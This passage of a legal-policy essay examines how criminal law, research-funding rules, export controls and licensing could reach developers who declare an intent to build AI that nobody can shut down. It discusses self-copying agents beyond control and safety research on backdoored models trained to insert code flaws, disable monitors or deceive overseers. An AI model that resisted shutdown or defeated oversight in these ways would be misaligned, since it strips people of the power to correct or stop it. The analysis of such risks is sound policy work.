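Section 842(p) of the same code applies a purpose test to information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it is a crime to teach or distribute instructions for making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending that somebody use the instructions in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such instructions to a particular person, knowing that person intends to use them that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

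A mining instructor and a terrorist could therefore hand out the same page on detonators, and only the terrorist would commit a crime. The law took three successive Congresses to pass, partly because members worried about free speech. In a shorter version of its report, the Congressional Research Service says that the law probably covers instructions sent over the internet, and that a court might extend it to advice on where to buy ingredients.

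Intent can be hard to prove even when everyone agrees on what the defendant said. Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had been to prison for arson, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003. Somebody asked how he had made his firebombs, and he explained. Prosecutors had to show that he intended his listeners to do the same. The jury deadlocked in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty.

Publishing the code of an unstoppable AI agent would not break this law, because such an agent is not an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction under federal law. A developer who released a model specially trained to teach nerve-agent production, hoping somebody would carry out an attack, would face much greater legal risk.

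### Research rules that look at the experiment

The US government's rules for funding dangerous biological research have mostly not depended on the scientist's motives. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research as work done for legitimate purposes that could also serve harmful ones, so good intentions did not exempt a scientist from the rules.

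A project fell into the policy's first category if it used an agent on the government's lists, such as the Ebola virus, if it was "reasonably anticipated" to have one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and if somebody could misuse the results to do serious harm with little or no modification. A second category covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. An outcome was reasonably anticipated if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded possible but highly unlikely results. A virologist who hoped to weaken a listed virus would still need approval if other experts thought she might strengthen it.

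These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months. The order applied to research that could have serious consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, most of them similar to those in the 2024 policy.

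The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), extends this to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" such an outcome. A scientist who seeks the outcome is covered because of her purpose, even if she fails. The policy also covers scientists who achieve it by accident or run a substantial risk of it, whatever they intended. Officials also dropped the list of agents and now judge the risk of each project.

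The government will not fund work that meets the definition. Projects that might meet it must go to a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals qualify. If an experiment becomes dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A university that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of future federal money for life sciences. It can also be held responsible for a violation by one of its scientists. Grant agreements must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue over a false statement under the False Claims Act, a law that allows triple damages.

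The policy has much less force over privately funded research. Universities that receive federal life-science funds must report privately funded work of this kind every year. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although refusing could hurt their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Pending bills include the Risky Research Review Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Separate regulations on the most dangerous pathogens already apply regardless of who funds the work.

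ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, calls the new policy "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Both spoke to a reporter whose article appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). According to the article, 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

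The table compares the main American rules.

| | What triggers it | Does purpose matter? | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Having a biological agent for a purpose that isn't peaceful | Yes, it decides the case | Life in prison |
| Section 175(b) | Having a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies | Only as an explanation for the material | 10 years |
| Section 842(p) | Teaching people to make weapons | Yes, the teacher's intent or the known intent of the student | 20 years |
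| 2026 research policy | Seeking, achieving or seriously risking a dangerous result | Sometimes, but risk alone is enough | Loss of funding and a five-year ban |

The government generally has to prove more about purpose to impose a heavier penalty, but smallpox is the exception. The chapter on biological weapons, listed in Justia's *Chapter 10* (2024), has a separate section on the variola virus, which causes smallpox. Anyone who knowingly possesses the virus without federal authority faces at least 25 years in prison, even if they were looking for a cure. Congress decided that smallpox was too dangerous for purpose to matter, much as the sponsors of the superintelligence ban have decided about AI.

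### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FBI could weigh Levenderis's ricin. In a weapons case, the quantity helps a prosecutor test the defendant's story. It would be little help against an AI developer, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and the founder could do all his damage with one copy. The prosecutor would therefore depend more heavily on the developer's own statements.

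A list of dangerous AI models would also go out of date within months, whereas the government can list the Ebola virus and expect it to be roughly as dangerous in ten years. A developer could change a listed model with a little further training. Officials could list abilities instead, such as a model's ability to break into computers or copy itself without help, but then somebody would have to test for them.

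A bigger difference is that removing human oversight isn't in itself a way of hurting anyone. Section 175 works because there are few reasons to possess weaponised ricin, and most of them are bad. A developer may want to put an AI beyond anyone's control because he distrusts governments or thinks the AI deserves its freedom. If Congress added AI systems to the things that nobody may possess except for a peaceful purpose, that developer would truthfully say that his purpose was peaceful, and he would probably be acquitted.

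People also have ordinary reasons to build software that nobody can switch off. Bitcoin has run since 2009 on computers around the world, and by design no person or government can shut down the whole network. It is legal in most countries, which suggests that resistance to shutdown becomes a matter for criminal law only when a system can do much more harm than a payment network can.

States had also broadly agreed that germ weapons were unacceptable before they criminalized them. No such agreement exists about uncontrollable AI, and successionists think building it could be a moral achievement.

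The closest match in biology is probably mirror life, meaning microbes built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Nobody has made them, but some scientists fear that natural defences would not recognise them and that nobody could stop them from spreading. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating such organisms, whether or not the scientist wants them to escape.

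The same policy is much less strict about AI. It mostly exempts purely computational work, even the design of new pathogens, until somebody proposes to make them. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a group of officials will monitor AI's uses in biology, but the policy doesn't ban them. The exemption relies on a laboratory step between the design of a pathogen and the danger, which an AI agent lacks because the finished code can itself escape.

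### A draft offence

An offence aimed at the founder would have to define loss of control itself as the forbidden purpose. The draft below is imaginary, but its damage figures come from California's SB 53.

1. A person must not develop, modify or release a dangerous AI system with the purpose that nobody will be able to correct or stop it.
2. A system is dangerous if, running without human oversight, it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An unfinished system is dangerous if it would have that ability when completed as planned.
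3. The prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the system was dangerous or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it was.
4. A person does not commit this offence by building a system in order to study loss of control, if people can stop it throughout the study and the researcher recorded the aim and the precautions beforehand. If the defendant offers evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it.
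5. Arguing that somebody should build such a system is not development. A declaration of purpose is evidence, but it cannot support a conviction unless the defendant's conduct corroborates it.

The first clause requires purpose because a knowledge standard would cover far too many people. A company that publishes its model's weights is practically certain that it can never recall every copy. But each copy normally runs on a computer whose owner can turn it off. The company doesn't aim to create a system that nobody can stop, so the draft doesn't cover it.

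That word also creates a loophole. The founder could give the only shutdown key to a friend abroad who shares his views and would never use it. The drafters could close the loophole by requiring that the *authorities* be able to stop the system, but then anyone who ran a capable model at home might be a suspect. It would probably be better to keep the word and let the jury decide whether the arrangement with the friend was a sham.

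The draft includes a danger threshold because of *Bond*. Without it, a student who wrote a chatbot that ignored the command to quit could face a felony charge. The most severe part of the draft is that the threshold depends on what the system could do, not on what its developer expects it to do, so a developer can't escape liability by believing that his AI will be kind.

One could object that this punishes people for a danger that may never materialise. Section 175 also punishes someone who makes ricin and never uses it, but the effect of ricin on the human body is well understood, while experts disagree about how a powerful AI would behave if nobody could stop it. The answer has to be that the founder is giving up the means of correcting his own mistake and has no right to take that chance with other people's lives. This won't persuade readers who think the risk is tiny. Courts would also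 have to decide whether the offence was compatible with the First Amendment.

### How the four developers would fare

The draft does not forbid anything the advocate has done, as its last clause makes explicit. But if she took up programming and the police found an agent on her computer, they would read her essays as evidence of its purpose, much as they may have read Kurtz's books. The last clause would require them to support that reading with evidence from what she had built.

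The founder is the most likely to be convicted. His engineers are developing the system, he stated the forbidden purpose in his announcement about the off switch, and an order to delete the shutdown code would be further evidence of it. His sincere belief that the model will be kinder than people would probably defeat a charge of attempted murder, but it is not a defense here.

The founder's lawyers would focus on the danger threshold, because the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt what an unfinished model would be able to do once complete. Government testers could measure the latest version and estimate how much further training would add, but an honest expert might have to give a wide range. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the founder had promised investors a system that could replace all of an army's hackers. If he had only promised a very independent personal assistant,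 he might well be acquitted.

The lone developer released his agent so that nobody could stop it, which meets the draft's purpose requirement even if someone can. The remaining question is what the agent can do. It is very unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage by renting servers and trading cryptocurrency, but that figure is more plausible if it breaks into other people's computers and copies itself onto them. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage without using AI.

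A developer might also be guilty of an attempt if he believed his agent was dangerous but it was actually feeble, just as Cheng Le was guilty even though his pills contained no ricin. This would be rare, because most people who announce unstoppable agents seem to consider them harmless or useful.

The warning executive is not guilty because, although she knows her systems may escape, she spends heavily on preventing it. Critics would reasonably call this a serious gap. Her systems are probably the most dangerous of all, and an escape that kills people does the same harm whether or not she tried to prevent it.

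The gap is hard to close without abandoning the purpose test. If the draft covered anyone who knowingly ran a substantial risk of losing control, as the 2026 biology policy does, it would cover her and perhaps every leading AI laboratory. That might be justified, but a policy that withholds grants can be much broader than a law that sends people to prison. A regulator could reasonably use the broader test to decide which projects need approval, and reserve prison for people who wanted control to fail.

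### Researchers who build misbehaving models

Safety researchers deliberately make models that behave badly so that they can study them, much as virologists grow viruses. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and it often didn't. Other researchers train models to resist shutdown or to deceive the people watching them.

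Suppose a researcher trains a capable model to disable one monitor inside a closed test, while she keeps the ability to switch off the machines. Her notes say "Goal: model defeats oversight", which, taken alone, sounds like a confession when a prosecutor reads it to a jury. But her purpose isn't to make the model unstoppable, so she hasn't met the first clause and doesn't strictly need the research defence.

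The defence is still worth having, because Kurtz also had a complete answer and his case still took four years to end. If a researcher had written a plan before the experiment, investigators would have a reason to stop early. Requiring such a plan would also make it harder for the founder to claim after his arrest that he was doing science. If he said he was releasing his model to see what would happen, he would be describing an experiment of a sort, but the defence would fail because nobody could stop it.

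The draft doesn't require the researcher to work for a recognised institution. That requirement would make the rule easier to administer and exclude amateurs who claim to run a laboratory at home, but it would also exclude students and independent researchers, who do some of the useful work in AI safety.

If a researcher's model escapes despite sensible precautions, she still isn't guilty, because she never wanted it to escape. She would lose the research defence, since the draft requires that people can stop the model throughout the study, but the prosecution would still have to prove that she had the prohibited purpose. She might face a negligence claim if her precautions were poor. The case is harder if a researcher publishes a misbehaving model's weights so that others can test their defences against it, because she no longer controls the copies, and somebody may remove the safeguards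 and let one loose. She would probably avoid conviction because she wants people to learn to stop such models, but a cautious lawyer would tell her to share the weights only with researchers she can identify.

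## Export controls and known end use

An end-use control is an export rule that applies because of what the exporter knows about how the buyer will use the item. For example, an American company can ship an ordinary dairy pump to most countries without a government licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer makes chemical weapons, because the pump can also move the ingredients of nerve gas.

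An end-use control depends on what a supplier knows about someone else's purpose, whereas the ricin cases depended on the purpose of the person who had the poison. A developer who declares an intent to build uncontrollable AI usually has to get chips or computing power from a supplier, and a supplier who has read the declaration can't easily claim ignorance.

### How a sale comes to need a licence

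The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover nearly everything an American business might sell abroad, apart from items such as weapons that other agencies control. Under *Part 736*, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will use it for, and whether the exporter is supporting a weapons project in another way, such as by financing it.

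The most advanced AI chips are on a control list, so sending them to China requires a licence even if the buyer has a harmless use for them. The regulations also forbid anyone to "knowingly" export an unlisted item, such as an ordinary pump, for a prohibited end use without a licence.

The end uses prohibited under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, military intelligence in certain countries, and some supercomputers and chip factories, according to the overview by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They do not include building an AI that nobody can shut down.

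Section 744.6 covers people as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, need a licence to perform any contract, service or job that they know will support certain weapons or military-intelligence work. An American engineer would need a licence to work in a foreign biological weapons laboratory, even if all its equipment was made locally. The rule on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, while the one on military intelligence covers Belarus, Burma, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries.

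Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The supplier is usually the one at risk, because the customer may be abroad and beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

### What counts as knowing

Export law sets a lower standard for knowledge than the Model Penal Code's practical certainty. BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

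Suppose a supplier thinks there is an 80% chance that a customer will use its pumps to make nerve gas. BIS could reasonably say that the supplier was aware of a "high probability" of that use, even though the supplier isn't practically certain of it. The regulations don't give a number for "high probability". BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a lower threshold, "more likely than not", along with a reasonable-person test. A 51% chance would have met that threshold. The regulations still used "high probability" in August 2026.

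An exporter can normally rely on what a customer says without investigating, unless there is a red flag, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. If there is one, the exporter has to ask questions, and it can't avoid liability by refusing to look at the answers.

It is less clear when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog raised this problem in discussing a case against Amplifier Research, and noted that the regulations do not address it. If a salesman reads a customer's alarming manifesto and tells nobody, BIS might say that his employer knew about it. A cautious company would assume so and tell its sales staff to report such statements.

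### Letters and the Entity List

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export requires a licence because of the risk of a prohibited end use. The company can't then argue that it was unaware of the risk. The requirement applies immediately, even to goods already on their way, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published broader rules.

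The Entity List names foreign companies, organisations and people. Exporters need a licence to send them the items specified in their listings. Officials can add a party if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that its activities threaten US national security or foreign policy interests. They don't have to show that anyone broke the law. The list isn't limited to weapons makers. In 2019 officials added several Chinese surveillance companies over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

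The Entity List is probably the closest thing to an existing remedy against a foreign founder who announces an AI with no off switch. Officials could use his announcement as evidence that his work threatens American interests, and they wouldn't have to show that it falls under a prohibited end use.

### Chips and model weights

BIS (2025) applied the end-use rules to AI training in a policy statement of 13 May. An exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will use them to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A licence may also be needed to transfer chips that are already abroad, or for an American to provide "any support" for such training. BIS also said that it might put foreign companies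 that do this training on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule.

The statement may have made it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* argues that the guidance BIS issued that day "confer[s] 'knowledge'" on exporters because it describes what suspicious transactions look like. BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, according to law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a centre of that size could run about 7,000 chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations there would take more than a year.

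The United States came close to controlling models as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports by country and put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. The rule didn't cover published weights. Two days before exporters had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In August 2026 the regulations still contained a cross-reference to the entry for model weights, but BIS was not enforcing the control.

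### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to control access to AI models for the first time. It told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

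The government was concerned that someone had got around Fable's safeguards and could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Nobody accused the company of wanting to lose control of its models. In the imagined cases, the order would have affected the executive who gave the warning, not the founder.

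The order's legal basis was weak. The letter relied partly on the military intelligence rule, which covers only a few countries, but it restricted foreigners everywhere. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code.

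Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sees only the model's replies, never its weights. The government might answer that a rival could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the replies. But people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that a reply could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled cyberweapon. That theory would justify restricting dangerous replies more easily than banning all foreign access.

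An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Before a court ruled, the government first allowed named organisations to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and then lifted the controls, as Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported on 30 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

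### A customer with a manifesto

Suppose a start-up in Zurich asks an American cloud provider to rent it several thousand chips in a Virginia data centre. Before the provider signs, a sales manager reads a manifesto in which the start-up's founder promises to build an AI that no one, including its makers, can ever shut down.

The chips will stay in Virginia, so under BIS's traditional view the provider isn't exporting them. Section 744.6 still covers the provider's service if the provider knows it will support a listed weapons or military-intelligence project. The manifesto makes the provider aware of a high probability that its customer will try to build uncontrollable AI, but this isn't a listed end use, so the provider doesn't need a licence.

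The provider should still read the rest of the manifesto. If the developer states there that the AI's first project will be a virus, the rule on biological weapons applies, and the provider can't avoid it by leaving that part unread. A prudent provider would also ask who is paying for the work and whether any army or intelligence agency will use the model, and would record the answers. It may accept the customer if the answers raise no concerns, or refuse simply because it dislikes the plan.

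If the start-up's headquarters were in Beijing, the May 2025 statement would give the provider more reason to check. The provider would still need a licence only if it knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. It wouldn't know that an army would get an AI its enemies couldn't switch off just because an army might well want one.

BIS could intervene by sending the provider a letter, but it would have to connect the start-up to an end use already in the regulations, or stretch the regulations as it did in June. It could also put the start-up on the Entity List. That would stop American companies from shipping it chips without a licence, but might not stop them from renting it computing power, because a listing restricts exports and remote use traditionally doesn't count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control this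 kind of remote access.

If the customer is the laboratory founder and his company is in California, nothing leaves the country, so the provider has even fewer duties under export law. That law could still apply if the provider knew he was building a biological weapon, if he planned to move controlled chips abroad, or if the provider gave controlled technology to his foreign engineers, which counts as an export to their home countries. Otherwise the provider can rent him the chips, and only a domestic licensing law would require him to get permission to use them.

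### Europe and China

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has a similar rule in Article 4. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for certain military uses. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence, which helps a supplier who isn't sure how to respond to a disturbing document. Member states can also pass laws that cover exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use.

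A Munich company that read the manifesto would have nothing to report under Article 4, because uncontrollable AI isn't on the European list of end uses either. But Article 5 applies the same method to surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations, so European lawmakers have already added an end use unrelated to weapons of mass destruction.

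On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26 (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The commerce ministry cited the aim of "ensuring that AI remains under human control" (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026).

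China's draft controls depend mostly on a model's training data, purpose, size and abilities. China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or with certain world-leading abilities. No rule in the published descriptions of the draft depends on whether a foreign buyer plans to remove the off switch. A small agent that could copy itself from server to server might need no licence.

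According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would also exempt technology that is already public and still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Washington tried to control that kind of access in June. Public consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register some transfers since the day the draft appeared.

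China's Export Control Law of 2020 is more relevant to the manifesto. Under Article 12, exporters must apply for a licence if they know, or should know, that an unlisted item, technology or service may endanger China's national security or interests. Chinese officials could easily apply this wording to an unstoppable AI, since it is broad enough to cover almost anything they object to.

### Could defeating human oversight become a prohibited end use?

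BIS could probably add this end use for exports of goods, software and technology. It already restricts items for certain supercomputers and chip factories as well as for weapons, though it justified those rules on military grounds. Services would be harder to restrict, because the Export Control Reform Act lists the kinds of project that Americans can be barred from supporting, and uncontrollable AI isn't one of them. Congress would probably have to amend the Act before BIS could stop the Virginia provider from renting out its chips.

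The new rule might require a licence to supply an item to a foreign customer if the supplier knows the customer will use it to build or run a capable AI system specially designed so that nobody can reliably stop it. Like the rule on chemical and biological weapons, it would have to apply worldwide, because people who want such an AI are as likely to live in Zurich as in Beijing.

A customer's declaration would matter more under this rule than under almost any existing law. It would give the supplier the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement before any training began. Officials could then question the customer and refuse the licence without proving to a jury that anyone meant harm. Customers could keep quiet, as under any rule based on declared intent, but a founder who wants to attract investors and engineers has to tell them something about the plan, and suppliers may hear about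 it.

Vagueness is a serious objection to an export control on uncontrollable AI. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in January 2025, would ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Its definition of AI includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", a phrase that comes from a statute already in force and describes ordinary AI. If BIS prohibited unlicensed exports for AI that operates without human oversight, a supplier might need a licence to sell a server to a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners.

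The regulations' definition of "intrusion software" is a better model. It covers software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, but only if the software also does something specific, such as extract data. It excludes legitimate products such as debuggers. A definition of oversight-defeating AI could likewise require that a system be designed to prevent shutdown and have a specific ability, such as copying itself onto new machines. It could exclude closed safety tests and systems that merely keep running when one server fails.

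Even that kind of drafting is difficult. Governments agreed in 2013 to control tools for intrusion software, but when BIS proposed American rules in 2015, security researchers protested that the rules would also cover tools they used to find and fix flaws. BIS didn't issue a revised version until 2021. AI safety researchers who share misbehaving models with colleagues abroad would have the same complaint.

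Suppliers might also refuse too many customers. A salesman can't judge whether a shutdown mechanism works, and his employer would lose much less by turning away a strange customer than by facing prosecution. The advocate might find that nobody will sell her a server for her website, even though she builds nothing. The order to Anthropic is another reason to worry, because BIS used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict access worldwide. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a proper process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Any rule that adds a new end use should at least require BIS to give written reasons for each letter, and each letter should expire unless BIS renews it.

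Open publication would remain the largest gap, because section 734.7 generally takes published software outside the regulations. The new rule could apply if the lone developer sold his unstoppable agent to a customer in Zurich, but probably not if he posted it on the internet for everyone. BIS could try to remove the exemption for such agents, but it would face a free-speech challenge like those over encryption code, and a licence requirement does little good once thousands of people have the file.

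## Refusing a licence because of the applicant's stated aims

The United States, the European Union, Britain and China all let companies train advanced AI models without a licence. If one of them began requiring licences, its regulator could stop a laboratory founder who had declared an intent to build uncontrollable AI much more easily than a prosecutor could. The regulator wouldn't have to prove a crime, because the founder would have to persuade it to grant a licence before he started training.

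It is unclear whether a licensing official could refuse a licence because of the applicant's stated aims. American courts have dealt with a similar question mostly in cases about people applying to become lawyers.

### Who needs permission to build AI

Under the June 2026 executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability, so a model that could not be shut down would fall outside the scheme if it had little ability to hack.

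The scheme soon looked less voluntary. Ten days later, the export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which the public could not use for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already made much the same complaint.

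The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August and kept it secret, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt cheaper models of the kind a lone developer might use. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models it covers as unanswered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials take an applicant's stated aims into account.

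China comes closer to a formal requirement, but only for services offered to the public. Providers whose generative AI could influence public opinion must file with the internet regulator, which had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials can take down a service whose provider hasn't filed, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains. The founder hasn't released anything, so he wouldn't need to file.

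Britain has no frontier AI law. In November a committee of MPs complained that the government's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation to see new models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since told the BBC that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

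### What a licensing law would examine

OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far American politics has since moved away from regulation. The remaining proposals mostly concern the system and its safeguards.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one of the more detailed licensing schemes. Before development begins, a developer would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe to release. The government could then control training, publication of the weights and access over the internet as separate stages. Mark and Scher borrow this structure from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. They think Congress would have to pass a new statute first, because courts are unlikely to let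 an agency claim so much power under an old one.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also require developers to submit plans in advance. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would license the independent organisations that check the largest developers. It would not license developers, but large ones would have to register. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the threshold involves revenue as well as $1 billion of AI spending over three years, so the founder's company would probably be too small to have to register. He would still have to publish a transparency report if he trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and deployed it.

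### Licences that look at the applicant

Regulators in other dangerous fields examine the applicant as well as the project. The Atomic Energy Act gives them the most discretion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a reactor if, in its opinion, licensing that applicant would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. It can also ask about an applicant's character. In 1968 a federal appeals court interpreted the security clause as including keeping nuclear material from people whose loyalties were not to the United States.

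In practice, the Commission has mostly judged an applicant's character by its conduct. After operators at Three Mile Island cheated in their licensing exams, the Commission examined the integrity of the plant's management before letting the undamaged reactor restart in 1985.

If Congress copied the "inimical" clause into an AI law, a regulator could probably refuse the founder a licence because of his announcement. He would have trouble winning an appeal, because the test depends on the regulator's opinion and judges rarely second-guess officials on national security. But the same discretion would let a regulator refuse a careful company because its chief executive had annoyed the president.

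Pathogen rules are more specific. Anyone who wants to work with listed germs or toxins, such as anthrax, must pass an FBI check. Federal law excludes felons, fugitives and users of illegal drugs, among others. Officials may also refuse someone they reasonably suspect of a terrorist crime or of knowing involvement with a violent organisation.

The explosives list is similar and includes people who have renounced American citizenship. This is about the closest the list comes to covering a declared attitude, but renunciation is a formal legal act that a clerk can look up. The founder probably isn't on either list. Congress could add "anyone who has declared an intent to build uncontrollable AI", but a clerk couldn't look that up, and someone would have to decide which statements counted, including jokes made on a podcast.

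Some AI agents may already need a British financial licence. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms that calling themselves providers doesn't remove the need for authorisation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). An authorised firm must be fit and proper, and the regulator must be able to supervise it effectively. An agent that invests customers' money under nobody's control would almost certainly fail the supervision test, whatever its developer believes. An agent that only trades its own cryptocurrency might not need authorisation.

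### Two bar cases from 1971

Sara Baird graduated from Stanford's law school in 1967 and passed Arizona's written bar exam. As the state's form required, she listed every organisation she had joined since she was 16, including the Girl Scouts, a church choir, the Young Republicans and the Young Democrats. But she refused to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or to any organisation "that advocates overthrow of the United States Government by force or violence". The bar committee stopped processing her application.

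In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the applicant by five votes to four. Justice Black, writing for four justices, thought that bar examiners may not ask about an applicant's beliefs in order to exclude her. Justice Stewart supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He objected that the question covered people who had joined a group without knowing what it advocated, and that the committee admitted it would reject an applicant who currently believed violent overthrow should be sought. Stewart wrote that a state may not act against a person "merely because of his beliefs".

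Justice White, dissenting, thought a state should not have to admit a lawyer who believes in violence "and intends to implement that belief". He and Stewart agreed that belief alone was not enough to refuse admission, but they disagreed about how freely a state could question applicants to find out what they intended.

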